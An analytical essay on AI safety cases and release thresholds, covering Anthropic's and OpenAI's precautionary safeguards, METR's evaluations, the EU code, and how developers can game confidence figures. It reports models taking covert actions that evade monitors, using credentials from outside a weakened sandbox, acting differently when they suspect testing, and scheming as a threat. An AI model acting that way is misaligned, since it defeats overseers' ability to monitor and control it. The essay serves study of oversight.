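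A board needs to know why the risk rating went up. If the assessors have become less certain, more evidence might bring it back down. If they have found that the model is more dangerous, the developer has to change the model or its safeguards. A rating of "low" alone doesn't show which of these happened, but Anthropic's explanation does, at least for this change.

### Acting as if a capability is present

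A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can keep testing or add the safeguards that the capability would require. Anthropic allowed the second option in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. Under this rule, a developer can't treat a model as safe merely because nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

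Anthropic first used the precautionary option for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people who had the model's help wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those written without it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and a conclusive answer would take more detailed study. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including programs that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

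OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High capability. It still treated the system as High capability and activated the corresponding safeguards.

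A developer can calculate when adding safeguards is better than more testing. Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, including the legitimate requests they block by mistake, and prevent a loss of 50 units if the model has the capability. The developer should then use them whenever the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If that chance is 30%, a perfect study would let the developer skip the safeguards 70% of the time, so it is worth at most 0.7 units. If the loss from doing the study, including the delay to the release, would be greater than that, the developer should release the model immediately with the safeguards. It can still do the study afterwards and remove them if they prove unnecessary.

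The safeguards in this example work perfectly. If they prevented only 90% of the loss, the remaining expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.5, which is more than the safeguards cost. The developer therefore still needs evidence, but now it needs evidence that the safeguards work. This may be easier to get, because engineers can attack a safeguard repeatedly and measure how often it fails, whereas a poor test score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities.

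Precaution also doesn't remove the need to rule out higher levels of risk. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 the third level of safeguards, it had to establish that the model didn't need the fourth. In 2026, it faced the same problem with "CB-2", its threshold for a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it made the same judgment about that model, noting that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. As a milder precaution, it kept expanded biological safeguards on both generally available models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

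Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but as a precaution it published the kind of report on sabotage risks that it would have had to publish if the model had.

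Anthropic has since rewritten this threshold and shifted the burden of proof. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress, but it need only find it "plausible" that automation is largely responsible.

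Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that treated a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out would have done so here.

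The difference may arise partly because precautions are less burdensome in biology, where a filter affects a small share of requests. No comparable filter would stop a company's own researchers from using AI to work faster. The industry-wide recommendations for this threshold also include protection against well-resourced states and malicious insiders.

### From evidence to verdict: Claude Mythos 5.2

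Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating at "low" and concluded that the model had crossed neither the CB-2 threshold nor the automated research threshold.

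The evidence on biology included an exercise in which teams used the model to work on difficult scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. In the other, 14 of 16 thought so.
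- No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were, and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The first two results suggest a more dangerous model, while the last two suggest it still can't replace an expert. Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentaries on system cards, agrees with the verdict but wants to know what result would have changed it. Without an answer, nobody can tell how close the model came to the threshold, or whether crossing it would have taken a feasibility score of 4 or 8.

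Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance, because each new model is only a little better than the last. Small chances of a mistake add up over successive models. If each of ten models has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold unnoticed, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

For misalignment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to do serious harm unnoticed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reproduces the main passage on covert capabilities, which says that Mythos 5.2 did better than earlier Claude models on several tests of covert action, especially when the monitor could not see its reasoning. Anthropic still considered the model's absolute performance low enough to support claims that monitoring would detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations.

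Other results were more reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the AISI incident. This is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in this kind of test.

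It is less clear how well the result carries over to real use, because Anthropic also reported that the model voices suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that an automated judge found, in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved otherwise, so readers don't know how far to adjust their confidence, or in which direction. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion would help, because the 43% would matter much less if the model behaved equally well in both conditions.

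Anthropic had a short evaluation from METR on automated research. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR wrote up these observations on 23 September, before finishing a much deeper study of Anthropic, and refers readers to that study for its broader view.

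Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's verdict on this threshold. He says METR's deeper study found that research inside Anthropic was accelerating by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment, but describes such ratings as "a function of vibes". In his description, the company collects a lot of data and then somebody makes a judgement, usually a good one.

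METR (2026) had explained in June that more hard tasks would increase its confidence. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone, because once a model passes the hardest tests available, running more of the same tests can't show what it is unable to do. It therefore relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

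### What outside evaluators can see

In autumn 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's models and risk reports with several levels of access, which affected what it could learn and what it could publish.

METR had access to the model for a limited period in its ordinary pre-release evaluations. For Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and it relied on these more than on its own tests. METR drafted the summaries for the system cards of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text.

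Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that external testing was consistent with its finding on automated research. But METR (2026) did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Such an evaluation can raise confidence in a narrow claim about capabilities but shouldn't add much to confidence in the top-level safety claim.

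METR based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. An evaluator with only the report can check whether the argument follows from the evidence in it, but can't find out what the company left out.

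In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, followed on 5 November 2026. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them.

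Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Because outsiders can't see this evidence, they can't find out whether they would have interpreted it differently. They have to decide how far to trust METR's conclusion, even if METR's confidence in it is well founded.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when the public risk report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important and a model has also crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the requirement doesn't apply if an outsider finds it plausible that one has but Anthropic disagrees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review at any time.

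### What the European code asks for

In Europe, developers also have to explain their decisions to a regulator. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it.

Under the chapter, a developer must define in advance, using measurable tiers, what level of each major risk it would accept. It may estimate risks in numbers, words or both. It can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for error or change in the sources of risk, in the assessment (for instance, testers may not have drawn out the model's full capabilities) and in how well the safeguards work.

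The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic once had a numerical margin, meant to give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power could reach a threshold. It dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict what margin was needed, and because one set of its tests hadn't been designed to establish the margin. A developer can therefore comply with the European code by choosing its own margin and defending it, and the regulator has no standard figure to compare it with.

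The developer sends the European AI Office a report that justifies going ahead. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The conditions are probably more useful than the margins for deciding when to gather more evidence, because they are close to a list of defeaters written in advance. If a developer writes that its argument depends on monitoring catching nearly all covert behaviour, both the developer and the Office know that a worse result in a monitoring test should reopen the decision.

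The chapter also requires independent outside evaluations, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. It doesn't specify how confident developers must be that a risk is acceptable.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases. The usual reason for adopting safety cases is their record in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this reason no longer applies if AI researchers borrow the name but leave out the methods that made safety cases work.

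Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases in AI. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, but AI researchers mostly write about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case written at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision already made.

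They also point out that in the published cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. They criticise a proposal to turn successful safety cases into fixed standards because it would remove the flexibility that safety cases were meant to provide.

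Some of this criticism has been answered. Barrett and colleagues' fragment supplies part of the missing argument by breaking the response to novel attacks into detection, revision and removal. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life. Anthropic's risk reports now appear every three to six months and cover some models used only internally, so they are no longer tied to individual releases.

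A more basic reply is that AI developers can't yet calculate from a model's training which dangerous abilities it will have, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on testing the trained model. Feakins and colleagues could answer that developers still make choices that affect safety long before release, such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that hides the model's reasoning.

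Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as a fair description of badly made safety cases. They argue that in a good one, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development, so developers don't have to choose between making a safety case and collecting evidence.

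Anthropic's August risk report gives four grounds for ruling out hidden misalignment, one of which is the way the company trained the models. From the training, Anthropic concluded only that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely", while from tests of the finished models it concluded that it was "unlikely". For now, knowing how a model was made seems to give its developer less confidence than testing it does.

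## What a fixed threshold costs and encourages

None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has promised to hold a model back until confidence in its safety reaches a stated figure. A board could make that promise by setting a threshold, say 99%, before development starts and committing to release no model that falls short of it.

### Why fix the number early

A board that waits for the assessors' report before choosing its threshold can easily persuade itself that 97% is enough. By then the company has spent its money, and a rival may have just released something better. The board is under less pressure before development starts, when nobody has promised customers a launch date.

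Setting the threshold early also helps anyone who objects to a release. An engineer then only has to show that the safety case falls short of the threshold, instead of persuading managers that the system is dangerous. Outsiders can compare the published confidence level with the published threshold, although they still need to know how the assessors arrived at that level.

Engineers can also use a threshold to decide when to stop gathering evidence, which Barrett and colleagues hoped would save effort on less dangerous systems. This benefit is smaller than it looks, because another test can be worth running even after confidence passes the threshold.

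The nearest thing to a trial of fixed thresholds in AI is Anthropic's old policy, which included a commitment to pause, though its thresholds concerned what a model could do, not how confident anyone was that it was safe. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of that policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he believes the old version made Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards). The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

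### Objections and replies

The board may choose the wrong number. Barrett and colleagues found no method for setting the threshold, and they think even 95% could be far too low for a high-risk system. Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once did, because AI changes so quickly. The board can instead decide in advance how to count gains and losses, then use that rule to calculate a threshold for each system. A system whose possible loss is 50 times its benefit would need 98.0% confidence, and a successor that could do ten times the damage for the same benefit would need 99.8%. The board can also change the rule, provided it does so before seeing the results and explains why.

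A threshold with disruptive consequences may distort the assessment itself. At Anthropic, where crossing the next threshold could have forced a pause, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

The best reply comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives to reward accuracy. The auditors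 then reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less, although the limit stayed the same. So the main problem was who paid the auditors. The lesson applies only partly to AI, because a second assessor of a safety case can only offer another judgement, not repeat a measurement as a second inspector of a chimney can.

People may also work on whatever counts toward the threshold and neglect the rest. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic focused so much on preventing model theft, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its network, that it did too little on ordinary security. A threshold for confidence in a broad top-level claim should cause less of this neglect than a list of required measures, since weak ordinary security would be a reason to doubt the claim.

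Finally, a developer that stops alone may fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The obvious remedy is a regulator that applies the same threshold to every developer. GovAI points out that Anthropic's own logic implies it should push harder for such regulation.

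### Passing without a safer system

The easiest way to meet a fixed threshold is to claim less. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a model wouldn't help lone amateurs carry out cyberattacks, but only 93% confident that it wouldn't help organised gangs. Confidence in a claim that covers both can't be above 93%. If the developer rewrites the claim to mention only amateurs, the case reaches a 99% threshold, even though gangs can use the model as before.

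To prevent this, the board should settle the claim's wording before the assessment begins, including what counts as "the system" and as "unacceptable risk". Barrett and colleagues suggest defining unacceptable risk with figures for the probability and size of a loss. A developer may have good reason to narrow the claim later, but it should then narrow the release to match.

Developers can also raise the overall confidence figure by rearranging the argument. Under the product rule, ten subclaims at 99% each give 90% overall. If the developer merges them into one subclaim, "the model copes with all ten hazards", and an assessor rates that at 99%, the overall figure rises to 99%. Leaving out a doubtful subclaim also raises the figure, and people can do it without meaning to. In the cyber fragment, dropping the side-claim about delays would raise the result from 17% to 22%. Since thorough cases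 score lower under this rule, the developer has little reason to look for missing subclaims.

Somebody else therefore has to look. Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of criticism, with the developer revising the case after each:

1. The team that wrote the case searches for weaknesses, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why.
2. Colleagues who did not work on it do the same.
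3. Outsiders, such as evaluation organisations or government agencies, do it again.

They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. External reviewers of one missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not set on confirming that the system was safe. The comparison with a trial holds only if the challengers have enough time and access, which outside evaluators of AI often lack.

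*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, recommends that developers also make the case that the system is unsafe. The engineer Nancy Leveson wants certifiers to concentrate on this negative case, but the SCSC thinks that might only replace one bias with another.

A third way to pass is to slightly raise the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. Seven parts at 99.0% give 93.2% overall, and seven at 99.3% give 95.2%. Nobody can reliably tell 99.0% from 99.3% when judging how managers will behave in a crisis, so a developer that needs 95% can get there without stating anything obviously false. Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors adjust or override calculated values, sometimes for good reasons. Barrett and colleagues want limits on such adjustments, or at least written reasons for them. It would also help if assessors recorded their estimates before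 anyone calculated the total, and if the board saw the result with and without the adjustments.

The developer can also keep ordering assessments until one is favourable. Suppose a system is unsafe and each assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that ten independent assessments all reject it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one pass is about 65%. A developer may do this without dishonesty, sincerely believing that the first assessor misunderstood the system and then thinking the same of the second. If the assessors all tend to make the same mistake, the chance of at least one pass is lower, but passes from several of them are also weaker evidence of safety.

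Hidden failures can reverse the right decision. In the earlier example, an assessment passed 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and the board started with 95% confidence. One pass raises that to 99.4%. But if the developer concealed two independent failures before that pass, the board's confidence should be only 36%.

Repeating an assessment does no harm if everyone sees all the results. With the same error rates, a rule requiring a system to pass at least six of ten independent assessments would let through only about 1 in 7,000 unsafe systems and reject an even smaller share of safe ones. The developer should therefore register every assessment before it starts and report every result, including those from before a repair.

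*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a different protection. Under its standard, a system has to pass several separate gates, so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control, and every score needs evidence that others can verify. Separate gates would stop a developer from hiding a weak area in an average, but not from narrowing a claim or choosing the best of ten assessments.

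### One line, several bands or a duty to improve

A threshold of 99% is right if releasing a safe system gains 1 unit and releasing an unsafe one loses 99. The expected gain from releasing a system with a confidence level of 99.1% is then 0.991 − 0.009 × 99 = 0.10, and for a system at 98.9% it is 0.989 − 0.011 × 99 = −0.10. Which side of the threshold each system falls on matters little to society, but it matters a great deal to the developer, which can sell one system to everybody and the other to nobody. The temptation to cheat is therefore strongest when a system falls just short of the threshold, and the small exaggeration needed to pass is also the hardest to detect.

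Graded bands reduce the temptation by attaching different conditions to different levels of confidence. A hypothetical scheme might look like this:

| Confidence | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Below 95% | No release |
| 95% to 98.5% | Release to vetted users, with close monitoring |
| 98.5% to 99.5% | General release with the riskiest functions blocked, and a new review after three months |
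| Above 99.5% | General release with routine monitoring |

The systems at 98.9% and 99.1% now get the same treatment. Systems at 98.4% and 98.6% are still treated differently, but their developers have less to gain from crossing a threshold, because both can release something. The conditions have to reduce the possible loss by more than they reduce the benefit. If blocking the riskiest functions cuts the loss from 99 to 50 and leaves the benefit at 1, the required confidence falls from 99% to 98%, and general release at 98.6% makes sense unless users can easily get round the block. A limited release also doesn't prevent harm that a single user can do.

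Other fields already use bands. SCSC describes three bands of risk taken from medical trials: risks no greater than those of daily life, a minor increase over that, and excessive risk. In the middle band, somebody has to argue that the benefits justify the risk. Airbags involve such a trade, since American regulators estimated early on that they had saved 4,000 people and killed 60 who would otherwise have survived. NICE, the British body that assesses new medical treatments, sorts them into bands by cost per year of good-quality life. It generally recommends the cheapest band, examines the middle one more closely, and considers the top one too expensive.

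SCSC notes that the organisation responsible for a service can still decide to accept a risk in the excessive band. The bands therefore constrain a developer only if somebody else can enforce them.

Under a standing duty to keep improving, like the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the developers at 98.9% and 99.1% must both ask whether another step would be worth the money and effort. Neither gains anything by moving its figure past a threshold, since passing one doesn't excuse it from doing more. But a developer can always say that nothing more is practicable, and outsiders have no figure to hold it to.

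Anthropic's current policy is closer to such a duty. It publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on the level of risk, whatever that level is. Karnofsky wants the goals to be "ambitious but achievable", just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for the world record. He has also seen colleagues hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next report. He concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

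These arrangements work better together. A regulator could set a minimum confidence level for release, attach conditions to the bands above it, and expect developers in every band to keep improving. The minimum would serve as a fixed threshold, but developers just above it would still have a reason to do more.

### A threshold that nobody can meet

Companies may be unable to meet even the minimum for the most dangerous systems. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) considers AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He asks whether a company could show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below about 0.25% over its lifetime. He puts the chance at less than 20% if companies build such AI within four years.

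One obstacle is theft of the company's models. Greenblatt thinks the company would have to protect them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Karnofsky quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls this level of security "currently not possible".

The other is "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. Greenblatt can imagine evidence reassuring enough to lower his estimate of scheming to about 3%, but he sees only about a 15% chance of getting it. The company would then need to cut the risk by another factor of 12. It could try monitoring and restrictions designed to work even if the system is hostile, but he thinks there is about a 40% chance that these can't reduce the risk tenfold without being too burdensome.

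Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates they would add the equivalent of six years of work, five of which would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own.

All these figures are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he expects other experts to start from different ones. His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values, though. Someone four times as optimistic would lower the 3% to 0.75%, still three times the limit.

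Greenblatt also points out that an 80% chance of being safe differs from an 80% chance of being able to show it. A developer might be 80% confident that its system isn't scheming but have no test that could change that confidence much. A high threshold would then block deployment even if the system was safe, and more assurance work wouldn't help.

He predicted that no company would hold back on its own just because it couldn't make such a case. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI thinks the company could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used an escape clause about competitors, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option, because the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. But it also sees a downside to dropping the commitment, since breaking a promise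 to pause would have attracted far more attention than reporting high risk.

An unreachable threshold also gives developers no reason to make partial progress. If the threshold is 99.75% confidence in safety, a company at 60% and a company at 95% both fail, although the second is much less likely to cause a disaster. Greenblatt considers a weaker limit of 5% risk more achievable, but doubts that it would change companies' behaviour much. He would rather see tests that could produce convincing evidence of danger or show which safety techniques work best. A test that can only support a safety case is of little use if the company would deploy anyway after a bad result.

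None of this shows the threshold is too high. If nobody can show that a system is safe enough, perhaps nobody should build it. Greenblatt's argument is about how competing companies will behave. A government could change that by enforcing the limit on all of them, though he thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Failing to meet the threshold is also weak evidence for persuading others to stop. More than nine months after Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that further work, including a large randomised trial, had not produced compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high.

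### What the people deciding should see

A board that sees only "98.9%, threshold 99%" will probably argue about the missing 0.1%. In *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, Bloomfield (2024) warns against this kind of "positional bargaining" and against reducing the decision to one dimension. He wants assessors to use probabilities to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that separately rates at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. By scientific agreement they mean that people with different interests, including outsiders, have reviewed the case thoroughly. In their example for cyber misuse, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect the decision-maker to ask why, which is more useful than debating the exact figure. But a board that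 often sees a low number beside three good ratings may learn to ignore the number.

The wording of a risk also affects how people respond to it. Patients are more likely to accept a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise stating the risk, so a board should read "a 1% chance that this claim is false" rather than "99% confidence". They also suggest a curve showing how likely losses of different sizes are, though they could not produce one from their own analysis. They have not tested the display on real decision-makers and recommend that someone other than its designers do so in a randomised trial.

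The diagram can accompany a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator takes personal responsibility for a judgement. The evaluator writes "I judge" that the system satisfies the claim, and signs. They also state that they understand the system and the stakes, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, have looked for doubts and biases, and know what evidence would prove the claim wrong. To make gaming harder, the statement could give the claim's original wording, the number of assessments the developer ordered, and the confidence figure before any adjustment.

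Bloomfield's version allows the evaluator to conclude that the case is insufficient for any judgement. A pass-or-fail threshold doesn't allow that conclusion, so a system that nobody understands gets the same "fail" as one that assessors have found to be dangerous. The board needs to know which of the two it has, because more evidence can turn a fail into a pass only for the first. SCSC counts a well-made safety case as a success even if it shows that the developer can't yet support its main claim.
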